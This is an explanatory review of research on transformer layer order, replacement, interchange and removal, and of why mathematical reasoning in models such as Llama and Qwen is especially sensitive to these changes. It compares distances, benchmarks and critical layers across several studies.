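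The example also narrows down what the changed layers may have disrupted. In a written solution, the text keeps the steps in order, because every later pass can use a product that the model has already written. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-weight version of GPT-3 to give only the final answer, its accuracy on GSM8K was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. The parallel Llama 2 could still arrange the steps in text, but it failed at the arithmetic inside each one. This fits the idea that a single calculation needs its layers in order, but provides little evidence about longer chains of reasoning.

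Even for arithmetic, the evidence is limited. Each of the three parallel layers contributed at only a third of its normal strength, which might be enough to cause a multiplication error. Sun and colleagues say only that the example "might indicate" a special dependence on order, and they do not report how many of the other wrong answers had a correct set-up. Cobbe and colleagues found that unmodified models also often make arithmetic mistakes, so arithmetic may be where any damage shows first.

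### Parallel pairs in a newer model

Llama 2 7B is also a weak model for testing mathematics. Its chat version solves only 23% of GSM8K in the tests by Calvo González and colleagues, so the scores reflect damage to a skill the model barely had. They ran the same tests on Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers and solves 82% of GSM8K. They ran neighbouring layers in pairs and added the outputs at full strength, without further training.

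To save time, they used a slightly different arrangement from a plain parallel run. The attention parts of both layers receive the same stream $x$, and both feed-forward parts then receive the combined result $s$. Leaving out normalisation, this gives

$$s = x + A_k(x) + A_{k+1}(x)$$
$$y = s + F_k(s) + F_{k+1}(s)$$

where $A$ and $F$ are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts, and $y$ goes to the next layer or pair. The second layer's attention therefore receives nothing from the first layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ARC here means the harder of its two sets of questions, and IFEval tests whether a written reply follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length.

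| Benchmark | Intact | 5 pairs | 6 pairs | 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.8 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| ARC | 66.2 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 52.6 |
| HellaSwag | 61.3 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 49.5 |
| WinoGrande | 74.5 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.3 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 15.9 |
| IFEval | 46.5 | 43.8 | 47.0 | 33.8 |

Mathematics scores again fell the most, so weak contributions or a weak model cannot fully explain the earlier result. With 11 pairs, the model kept only 19% of its original score on GSM8K. It kept between 64% and 67% on the four multiple-choice tests, after rescaling to account for guessing.

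ARC no longer stands out. With 11 pairs it kept about the same share as HellaSwag, and with five it kept a larger share. This is another reason to doubt that ARC's fall in Llama 2 reveals something general about reasoning.

GSM8K scores did not decline steadily either. The score was almost 14 points higher with six pairs than with five, a difference much too large to be chance on a test of about 1,000 problems. The damage to mathematical performance evidently depends on more than the number of layers out of order.

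Calvo González and colleagues offer a different explanation from the one in the Llama 2 study. Citing research that traced arithmetic to a small set of weights, they suggest that running layers in parallel interferes with a few fragile circuits and leaves general language ability largely intact. Mathematics would then be sensitive because so little of the network performs it, whether or not it requires sequential steps. Both explanations could be true, since a small circuit could also need its layers in order, but the parallel experiments do not provide a way to distinguish them.

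In the smaller Qwen3 4B, running nine pairs of layers in parallel cut GSM8K accuracy from 85% to under 4%. Training only the paired layers on general text from RedPajama then raised it to 49%. Because this text did not focus on arithmetic, the layers had probably kept much of what they needed and adapted to the new arrangement.

### Models that tolerate reordering less well

Sun and colleagues repeated their experiments on two other models of similar size. Mistral 7B, whose design is close to that of Llama 2, gave very similar results. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of its layers. Transformers with residual streams therefore differ in how well they tolerate reordering, and the paper does not establish why Pythia tolerates it less.

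Transformers for other kinds of data can also be sensitive to layer order. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examines tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the layers reduced accuracy from 80.6% to 65.0%, and reversing them reduced it to 68.2%. Reversal was slightly less harmful than shuffling, the opposite of the result for Llama 2. But this experiment reversed the whole stack, including the first and last layers, which language models can rarely do without.

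A model can also learn to choose the order of its layers for each input, as Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) showed in *Library of Layers (LoL)*. On sudoku and maze puzzles, their model used different orders for different solution strategies, and controlling the order could make it apply a particular strategy. This shows that the order of layers can carry part of an algorithm, at least in a model trained to vary it. The same design also produced different orders for different languages and scripts, so the effect is not limited to reasoning.

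### Long answers

GSM8K also differs from the other Llama 2 benchmarks because it requires a long written answer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an early mistake can ruin the rest of the solution. Even if mistakes are independent, a longer solution offers more chances to make one.

Suppose that an intact model gets each step right 98% of the time and a disturbed one 90% of the time. On a one-step problem, the disturbance lowers the success rate by 8 points. With four steps, the rate falls from $0.98^4 \approx 92\%$ to $0.90^4 \approx 66\%$, and with eight, from 85% to 43%. Modest damage to each step can therefore cause a large drop in mathematics scores, because mathematics problems often take many steps.

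This could account for much of the fall in Qwen3 14B. If every GSM8K problem took four independent steps, the drop in score from 82.3% to 15.9% would mean that accuracy per step fell from about 95% to 63%. The disturbed model would have kept 66% of its accuracy on each step, almost exactly the share it kept on the multiple-choice tests. The match is only suggestive, because real problems take between two and eight steps and the steps are not independent.

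Answer length alone does not explain why mathematics falls first. IFEval also requires written answers, yet the model kept 73% of its original score there. An IFEval reply can meet a minimum length even if one of its sentences is false, but a wrong product in a word problem usually makes the final answer wrong. The Llama 2 study did not include arithmetic questions with very short answers, which are needed to separate the effect of layer order from the effect of many steps.

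## Replacing a layer compared with exchanging two layers

Experiments on two layers at a time are easier to interpret than reordering 15 layers at once, which changes so much in a model that it is hard to tell what went wrong. Two layers may be called interchangeable because one can replace the other, or only because it doesn't matter which runs first. Garcia, an independent researcher, measured these properties separately in *No Free Swap*, released in May 2026. Some layers can run in either order with little effect even though neither can replace the other.

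### Two distances between layers

Both measurements compare the next-token probabilities of the intact model, $p$, with those of a changed one. Let $p_{i \leftarrow j}$ be the probabilities after copying layer $j$'s weights over layer $i$, and $p_{i \leftrightarrow j}$ those after exchanging the two layers. With $\mathbb{E}_x$ as the average over a set of prompts, the replacement and interchange distances are

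$$d_{\text{rep}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p_{i \leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p_{j \leftarrow i})\Big)$$
$$d_{\text{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

Either layer in a pair can replace the other, and the formula uses the larger of the two distances. Garcia calls this conservative, but it makes replacement look worse compared with interchange. Using the mean of the two directions instead lowers the average replacement distance between neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B from 1.13 to 0.75, but hardly changes the ranking of the pairs.

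Garcia counts two layers as similar if their distance is below 0.10, and as strongly similar if it is below 0.05. Suppose the intact model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each. A changed model that gives them 63% and 37% is at a distance of about 0.036, and one that gives them 71% and 29% is at about 0.10.

### Why exchanging two layers can change so little

Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the contributions that two neighbouring layers compute from a stream $x$. In the usual order, and then with the layers exchanged, the stream that leaves the pair is

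$$y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$
$$y_{\text{int}} = x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

If the contributions are small enough, a first-order expansion approximates the effect of one layer on the other:

$$g(x + f(x)) \approx g(x) + J_g f(x)$$

Here $J_g$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at $x$, a matrix that gives the rate at which each number in $g$'s output changes with each number in its input. The term $J_g f$ is therefore the change in the second layer's contribution caused by the first layer. Expanding both orders and subtracting gives

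$$y_{\text{int}} - y \approx J_f g - J_g f$$

The contributions $f$ and $g$ have cancelled, because both layers still run. Only their effects on each other remain. If we instead overwrite the second layer with a copy of the first, the result is $y_{\text{rep}} = x + f(x) + f(x + f(x))$, and

$$y_{\text{rep}} - y \approx (f - g) + J_f f - J_g f$$

The term $f - g$ appears because the second layer's contribution is removed and the first layer's is added twice. For example, suppose $f$ and $g$ are at right angles and each have length 3, and each layer's effect on the other has length 0.3. Exchanging the layers changes the stream by at most 0.6, while $f - g$ alone has length $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$.

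*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) derives the same kind of expansion for the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer. If we multiply both contributions by a small number $\tau$, the effect of reversing their order is proportional to $\tau^2$. Halving the contributions therefore cuts the effect of reversing the order to a quarter, but halves the effect of removing one of them.

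In the same expansion, running the two layers in parallel and adding their outputs gives $x + f + g$, which differs from the intact result only by $J_g f$. Exchanging two layers can be harmless even when running them in parallel is not, because $J_f g$ and $J_g f$ can cancel in the difference between the two orders.

| The two layers' contributions | Replacement distance | Interchange distance |
|---|---|---|
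| Nearly the same | Small | Small |
| Different, with little effect on each other | Large | Small |
| Different, and one needs the other's result | Large | Usually large |

The second row describes layers that share a format but perform different functions, as Sun and colleagues proposed for the middle layers of Llama 2. An arithmetic step that uses an earlier result belongs in the third row.

The approximation is less reliable in a real model. Garcia estimated the norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a small change in its input. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm is 17.7 at layer 0, about 1.5 at layer 4 and 0.75 at layer 20. These values are not close to zero, so the layers could affect each other considerably. But the norm applies only to the direction the layer magnifies most, and another layer's contribution may point in a different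 direction.

Lad and colleagues provide more direct evidence from Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They exchanged two neighbouring layers and compared what each layer added in its new position with what it had added in its old one. The contributions generally stayed similar, as expected if layers have only small effects on each other. But in the first half of the model, a feed-forward network that moved one place earlier often added something closer to the output of the network it had displaced. These neighbouring networks seem to do overlapping work, with whichever runs first doing more of it. In the second half, the networks kept their own contributions, which were almost perpendicular to their neighbours'.

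### GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, which form 276 pairs. Garcia measured the replacement distance for every pair on 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The distance was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs and 2.60 for the other, layers 0 and 1. It was also below 0.10 for most pairs within layers 3 to 12. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036.

Garcia also writes that every pair involving layer 0 or layer 23 was above 2.0. This cannot be true of layers 22 and 23 if only one neighbouring pair exceeded 0.10. The first layer is clearly a special case, but the evidence about the last layer is inconsistent.

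Exchanging neighbouring layers in this model gave similar distances, as expected if the layers do nearly the same thing. Even so, replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour worked no better than skipping it. Skipping layer 5 raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 19.19 to 20.17, and replacing it with a copy of layer 4 raised it to 20.45. The difference was much larger when Sun and colleagues filled the middle of Llama 2 with copies of one layer.

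An average over prompts can also hide large errors on a few of them. For layers 4 and 5, the distance was 0.036 on average but 0.25 on the worst prompt. A change that mostly affected the digits in a calculation would barely affect the distance measured on general text.

### Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B

In Qwen3-8B, replacement and interchange give very different results. Garcia tested the 102 pairs of layers that are at most three places apart. The lowest replacement distance was 0.171, for layers 15 and 17, whereas 18 pairs had an interchange distance below 0.10. Layers 25 and 26 had an interchange distance of 0.056 and a replacement distance of 0.334, so their order matters little even though they do different things.

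The 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B has smaller distances for both replacement and exchange. Exchange did less harm than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, but the replacement distance was already below 0.05 for 27 of them.

Garcia then used the distances to choose which layers to remove, scoring each layer by its distance to its closest partner and removing those with the lowest scores. The table gives the resulting percentage rise in perplexity on WikiText-2.

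| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2 | 48.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4 | 116.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 142.1 |

In Llama, choosing which layers to remove by interchange or by replacement leads to the same loss of performance, although the two methods remove different parts of the model. With three layers, for example, interchange selects layers 24 to 26 and replacement selects layers 9 to 11. A random choice of three layers did just as well.

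In Qwen, choosing layers by interchange appears far safer, though the advantage may be overstated. For three and five layers, the interchange choices in the table were limited to layers 15 to 21, a region already known to be similar. When Garcia spread the choices out, perplexity rose by 15.3% for three layers and 55.1% for five.

The choices also don't follow from the published distances. Layers 25 and 26 are closest by interchange, and layers 15 and 17 by replacement, so the rule should have started by removing layer 25 or 26 for interchange and layer 15 or 17 for replacement. Garcia instead removed layer 17 for interchange and layer 32 for replacement. The choices may come from an earlier set of scores. In another check on Qwen, replacement distance predicted the damage from removing a layer better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. The evidence that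 the two distances disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence for pruning by interchange.

The two models also differ in whether removing a layer or replacing it with another does more harm. In Llama, removing layer 11 adds $\ln 1.092 \approx 0.088$ nats of loss per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). But layers 11 and 12 have a replacement distance of only 0.005, so layer 11 apparently does something useful that layer 12 can also do. In Qwen, removing layer 17 adds only 0.025 nats, but no pair has a replacement distance below 0.17, so a wrong contribution seems to do more harm there than a missing one. These figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough.

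### Training and the distance between layers

The gap between replacement and interchange grows during training. Garcia used published checkpoints of 24-layer Pythia models to follow them from their random starting weights to step 143,000. The average replacement distance between neighbouring layers, minus the average interchange distance, rose from 0.035 to 0.263 in the model with 410 million weights and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the model with 1.4 billion. A few pairs account for much of the increase, since the median gap in the larger model was only 0.067 at the end.

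The gap between the two distances can grow simply because both grow as the layers learn to do something. The ratio of the interchange distance to the replacement distance would show whether order comes to matter relatively less. In smaller 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, this ratio rose towards 1, from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 30,000 steps. The absolute gap grows in the Pythia models, but it is not clear that training generally makes layers easier to reorder than to replace.

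The ratio also depends on how far apart the layers are, and layers can mostly be reordered only over short distances. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging two neighbouring layers is on average less than half as harmful as replacing one with the other, but for layers three places apart, exchange is almost as harmful as replacement. In a 16-layer model that Garcia trained, exchanging layers four places apart was typically worse than replacing one with the other, which conflicts with Garcia's general statement that exchange is never the more harmful of the two.

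### Benchmarks, and one arithmetic task

Garcia's benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions and LAMBADA, but not mathematics. Removing layer 17 from Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 66.2% to 49.6% on LAMBADA, but only from 74.6% to 71.4% on HellaSwag. Accuracy on WinoGrande did not fall.

LAMBADA requires an exact word but no calculation or long answer. Its sharp fall suggests that mathematics could be sensitive partly because it needs an exact output. But with five layers removed, LAMBADA's fall no longer stands out. With scores rescaled to account for guessing, the model kept 61% of its LAMBADA score and 53% of its WinoGrande score, although the WinoGrande figure is noisy because the intact model was only 13 points above chance.

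Lad and colleagues also tested the effects of deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and the easier ARC questions. They again did not test mathematics. The results followed the same pattern as those for the models' next-token predictions.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with depth-grown ones, which start training with few layers and gain more along the way, and its tests include arithmetic. Exchanging two single layers hardly affected either kind. The ordinary model's performance soon dropped when longer blocks were exchanged, and it fell to chance level with blocks of eight middle layers. The grown models were less affected, especially on LAMBADA, so the training method affects how much layer order matters.

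The losses were generally smaller on LAMBADA than on an arithmetic task with assigned variables. Because every layer still runs once and at full strength, this supports the idea that mathematics depends more on layer order. However, as with GSM8K in the Llama 2 experiments, the arithmetic task may simply be more fragile.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues proposed that layers work in four stages as the model predicts the next token. They based this on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

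| Stage | Where | What the layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build up information about meaning and context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn that information into likely next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove unlikely tokens and settle the probabilities |

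The middle layers cover two stages, feature engineering and prediction ensembling. To find the border between them, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the hidden state at an earlier layer. These predictions stay very uncertain through the first half of the layers and then become steadily more definite. Around the same depth, "prediction neurons" start to appear. These are feed-forward units that raise the scores of particular tokens. Near the end of the model, units that lower such scores outnumber the prediction neurons.

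Evidence that the first half of the model builds up meaning comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same sense in two sentences. Its accuracy peaked near the middle layers but stayed below about 65%, when guessing would give 50%.

Later work supports detokenization best. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) copied internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts join word fragments. In Llama 2 7B, this happens at layer 1, within the beginning group that Sun and colleagues identified. Across twelve models, joining fragments took one to five layers in models that encode word order by rotating vectors inside attention, and five to ten in models that add a learned position vector to the input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs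 of the same process in the weights, without running the model.

GPT-2 adds learned position vectors, so its detokenization may extend well into the layers that Garcia found replaceable. A group of similar layers does not have to match a single stage.

The border at the halfway point is less certain. The replacement distances in GPT-2 Medium fit it fairly well, with layers 3 to 12 in one group and 13 to 23 in another. But neither the three phases of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nor the groups that Westerhoff and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B have a border there.

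*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also found that prediction starts earlier than the four stages suggest. Early layers tend to predict common words, and later layers replace many of these predictions as they take in more context. Models settle on function words such as "the" early but need more layers for content words and recalled facts. The stages may therefore begin and end at different depths for different tokens. Lad and colleagues allow for this by describing the borders between stages as approximate and saying that one layer can take part in several stages.

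None of the four stages is a reasoning stage, and Lad and colleagues leave reasoning to future work. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three stages in which the first layers turn language into abstract representations, the middle layers reason with them, and the last layers turn the results back into language. It uses three sets of logic problems and GSM8K. It divides the reasoning layers into active ones that carry out the inference and idle ones that are redundant, so even on logic problems the model may not need every middle layer.

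## Removing one layer at a time from Qwen and Llama models

To find which layers mathematics depends on most, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed each layer in turn from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on mathematics and trivia. Removing one particular layer could eliminate most of a model's mathematical ability but much less of its factual knowledge.

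### Zeroing the layers of eight models

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the resulting base model further. To test whether this further training changes which layers matter, Nepal and colleagues compared each base model with three other versions: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger model (distillation), and one trained with rewards for answers that a program could check (reinforcement learning).

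To remove a layer, the researchers set its attention and feed-forward weights to zero, so that both parts output only zeros. This is the same as skipping the layer, because the residual stream passes through unchanged in a pre-norm model. Qwen is pre-norm, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and so is Llama. The paper instead writes the result as a normalised copy of the previous layer's output, which would rescale the stream.

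Each model with one layer removed wrote solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems and the 500 problems in MATH500, and answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions. With this many questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most about 2 percentage points.

Removing layer 23 (counting from 0) from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced mathematics accuracy by 60–80%. Removing layers near 23 from Qwen also reduced accuracy, but by less. Nepal and colleagues call layers with such large effects critical, but they set no numerical threshold, so how many layers count as critical is partly a matter of judgement. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out.

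Those trivia figures presumably exclude the earliest layers, because Qwen could not write coherent text without layer 1, and neither could Llama without its first two layers. Llama was also sensitive to the removal of some of its last layers.

The scoring was also more forgiving for trivia, because a reply counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, whereas a single wrong digit could make a mathematics answer wrong. Answer length probably matters too, but it can't explain the whole pattern. If mathematics suffered only because its answers are long, removing any layer should do similar harm. Long answers can only exaggerate an existing difference between layer 23 and the others. For two of the Llama versions, the trivia prompt also asked for step-by-step thinking, and trivia still had no critical layer.

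### Fluent text with wrong arithmetic

Nepal and colleagues show what the damaged models write when asked how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The correct answer is 5 hours.

| Step | Qwen without layer 23 | Llama without layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 8 / 20 = 0.4 pages per minute (correct) | 20 / 8 = 4 minutes per page (should be 2.5) |
| Total minutes | 120 / 0.4 = 2,400 (should be 300) | 120 × 4 = 480 (correct) |
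| Hours | 2,400 / 60 = 30 (should be 40) | 480 / 60 = 96 (should be 8) |

Both models explain their steps in normal English and choose the right operations, but get the arithmetic wrong. Llama 2 failed in the same way on the clothing problem when three of its layers ran in parallel. All four mistakes here are in division, although Qwen divides 8 by 20 correctly. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common this kind of failure is.

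Some of the same researchers later measured fluency directly in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They removed single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and counted how often the output repeated itself. Near the sharp drops in accuracy in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely intact. By contrast, Mistral rambled on after giving a valid answer when one of its later layers was removed, but its accuracy didn't fall.

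Layer 23 of Qwen also matters outside mathematics. When Shrestha and colleagues removed it, the model made many more bracket errors in Python code, such as closing a square bracket with a round one. Matching brackets requires no arithmetic, but the model must keep exact track of earlier symbols. Removing a layer affected summaries of news articles much less, although summarizing also requires the model to generate text. Layer 23 may therefore matter most for tasks that need exact symbols, including mathematics.

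### How the layers group tokens

Nepal and colleagues also looked for a change in the hidden states around the critical layers. They ran a long text through each model once, grouped the tokens at every layer into 50 clusters by the similarity of their hidden states, and compared each layer's clusters with those at layer 0. Earlier work on BERT suggests that the first layer groups tokens of the same kind, such as numbers with numbers and operators with operators.

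Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well two clusterings $C$ and $D$ agree:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(C, D) = \frac{I(C, D)}{\big(H(C) + H(D)\big)/2}$$

$$H(C) = -\sum_i P(i) \log P(i), \qquad I(C, D) = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \log \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of tokens in cluster $i$ of $C$, $P(j)$ is the share in cluster $j$ of $D$, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in both. The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a random token's cluster. The mutual information $I$ is how much that uncertainty falls when we know the token's cluster in the other clustering.

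For example, suppose layer 0 puts the tokens "3" and "5" in one cluster and "+" and "=" in another. If a later layer keeps the same clusters, NMI is 1. If it puts "3" with "+" and "5" with "=", knowing a token's old cluster doesn't help predict its new one, and NMI is 0.

On mathematics, NMI fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, and both ranges include the critical layers. On trivia, it hardly changed at any depth. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that the critical layers bring together tokens of different kinds, because solving a problem requires relating its numbers to its operations.

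They call this analysis exploratory, mainly because each task had only one prompt. For mathematics, they joined 14 MATH500 problems and their solutions into a single text. Other problems might move the drop to different layers, and one prompt isn't enough to tell how far. The models could also attend to earlier problems while reading later ones, which they can't do when given each problem separately. And they only read finished solutions here, whereas in the removal experiment they had to write their own.

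The flat result for trivia may also have little to do with reasoning. The trivia prompt joined 20 short questions and answers, so it probably contained far fewer tokens than the mathematics prompt. With the same number of clusters, fewer tokens means smaller clusters, and NMI tends to rise when clusters are small. If every token had its own cluster, NMI would be 1 at every layer, whatever the model did. The results were similar with between 10 and 70 clusters, which makes this less of a concern, but a fairer comparison would use texts of equal length. Nepal and colleagues suggest a different reason, that trivia has fewer kinds of tokens to mix, in which case NMI partly measures a text's vocabulary.

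### Sensitive layers and heads in Qwen3-8B

Song and colleagues removed single layers from the newer Qwen3-8B and had it write solutions to GSM8K problems, with either one or four worked examples in the prompt. In both cases, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 was especially harmful, and the largest drops in accuracy exceeded 50 percentage points.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found a border between groups of layers at layer 6 in this model. But they could skip the layers above 25 with little effect on MMLU-Pro, whereas GSM8K accuracy collapsed without layer 35. The difference could come from the task or from the scoring method, which Song and colleagues found can change how important the deep layers appear.

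Song and colleagues then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Most removals had little or no effect, but a few cut accuracy by about 60 points. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the heads share eight sets of keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and retrieve information. Heads that shared a set caused similar losses when removed.

Song and colleagues call the few important heads "reasoning heads", which goes further than the evidence. Layer 35 is the last layer, so no other layer can use its output before the model predicts the next token. These heads may help to calculate a digit, but they may also copy a number from earlier in the text or put the answer into the form that the grader expects. One could distinguish these possibilities by removing the same heads while the model copies numbers without calculating.

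In a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, no tested head mattered nearly as much. The largest drops were about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. With about 1,000 test problems, the last two could be chance. The weak effect in layer 18 is consistent with a test by Nepal and colleagues, who removed the attention and feed-forward parts of layers separately. In the instruction-tuned Llama, removing layer 18's feed-forward network did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing its attention did very little. Both parts contributed in layer 15 of Llama and layer 23 of Qwen 2.5.

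### Relative depth

The table gives the relative depth of each sensitive layer, using the layer counts in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, *Qwen3 Technical Report* and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Number of layers | Sensitive layers for mathematics | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15, 18 | 0.47, 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23, 35 | 0.17, 0.64, 0.97 |

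Llama's critical layers are near the centre of the stack, while Qwen 2.5's is well past it. The NMI drops follow the same pattern, at relative depths of 0.41–0.56 in Llama and 0.71–0.89 in Qwen 2.5. Layer 23 appears in both Qwen models, but at quite different relative depths.

Layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 falls just inside the middle phase defined by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, which ends at 85% of the depth, but a division into thirds puts it in the last third. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, divided the layers into thirds when they applied the same removal method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model that also accepts images. Mathematics depended most on the last third, layers 19 to 27 (0.68–0.96 of the depth). The researchers limited answers to 128 tokens, so some errors may have come from solutions too long to finish.

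Qwen models may handle other tasks, not just mathematics, at a later relative depth than Llama models do. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) examined attention heads that pick out the correct option in a multiple-choice question. In the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the heads that did this best were in layers 16 to 22 (relative depth 0.57–0.79), closer to the end than in Llama models. In any case, the depth of a critical layer in one model family does not reliably predict its depth in another.

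### Whether further training moves the critical layers

Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers in all four versions of each model they studied. The pattern also held across MATH500's five difficulty levels and seven subjects. The researchers conclude that the critical layers form during pre-training and that later training refines them.

The experiment tested only finished base models, so it doesn't show when in pre-training critical layers form. It also doesn't show that ordinary text is enough to produce them, because the Qwen Team reports that Qwen 2.5's pre-training data included the training data for Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics. The distilled Qwen started from a different model than the others did, since *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) lists it as a descendant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its critical layer was still layer 23, which makes the stability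 more striking.

Song and colleagues conclude instead that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. On GSM8K, removing one early or middle layer could lower accuracy by 60 points or more in both Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version. The distilled model had higher accuracy with all its layers and was slightly more robust to the removal of a deep layer. This difference is modest, and both models were sensitive to the removal of mostly the same layers.

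Song and colleagues also copied the matrix that produces attention's output from one model into the same layer of the other. Putting the base model's matrix into the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, with the losses coming from replacements in the early and middle layers. Putting the distilled model's matrix into a middle layer of the base model slightly improved the base model. When they replaced layers cumulatively, the distilled model lost up to 40 points after the first few replacements. They take this as a sign that the early layers are crucial to distilled reasoning, but the loss may also occur because parts from two models work badly together.

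Both conclusions can be true, because Nepal and colleagues look at which layers cause the largest drops, while Song and colleagues also consider how large those drops are. Suppose that removing one layer lowers a base model's accuracy from 50% to 10% and its distilled version's from 80% to 40%. The layer is critical in both models, but the distilled model keeps half its accuracy and the base model only a fifth.

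Evidence from other models also suggests that further training mostly improves what the model already has. In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the weight changes from training Qwen3-8B-Base and added them to one block of layers at a time. Changes to the middle layers improved MATH500 scores more than changes near either end. The pattern was much the same for reinforcement learning and for distillation in which a stronger model gives feedback on the trained model's own answers.

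### What a critical layer does and does not prove

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) calls a group of components necessary if removing it lowers performance, and sufficient if the model performs equally well with only that group intact. Removing a layer tests only whether that layer is necessary. Li and colleagues likewise say their results show necessity but "not sufficiency or exclusive responsibility".

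A layer can be necessary even if another layer does the calculation. In Joy's problem, an earlier layer might work out that 120 / 0.4 is 300, and the critical layer might only copy this result to the token where the model writes it. Removing the critical layer would then make the model write a wrong number, even though the earlier layer still did the division correctly.

A layer might also add a constant that later layers rely on, like the massive activations in Llama 2. Researchers could test this by replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many inputs instead of with zero. If mathematics recovered, the layer mainly supplied a constant. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zeros, averages and values from other inputs, and found that their effects on predictions differed by at most seven percentage points. But it removed individual units and attention channels, so the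 choice of replacement could matter more for a whole layer. The fluent text and modest losses on trivia make it unlikely that the critical layers supply something every task needs.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a layer can take part in a calculation without being critical if other layers do the same work. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studied solutions that go wrong because the model writes a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse. Across five models, the choice of sign mostly became clear in the last quarter of the layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting a single direction from the residual stream reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in a calculus task. The same method changed almost nothing in Phi-4, because about 15 layers contributed to the sign. Removing any one of those layers would probably do little harm, so a search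 for critical layers would miss them all.

Removing a layer also disables all its neurons at once, so the resulting drop in performance can't show which of them a calculation needed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the most important feed-forward neurons for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The neurons for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) were in the same mid-to-late layers as those for social and physical reasoning, but were largely different neurons. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for one formal task reduced accuracy by 32% on other formal tasks and by only 3% on tasks of other kinds.

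Removing a single layer also doesn't show what will happen when several are missing. If two layers can compensate for each other's absence, each will seem unnecessary until both are removed. Shrestha and colleagues therefore call single-layer removals "diagnostic rather than predictive".

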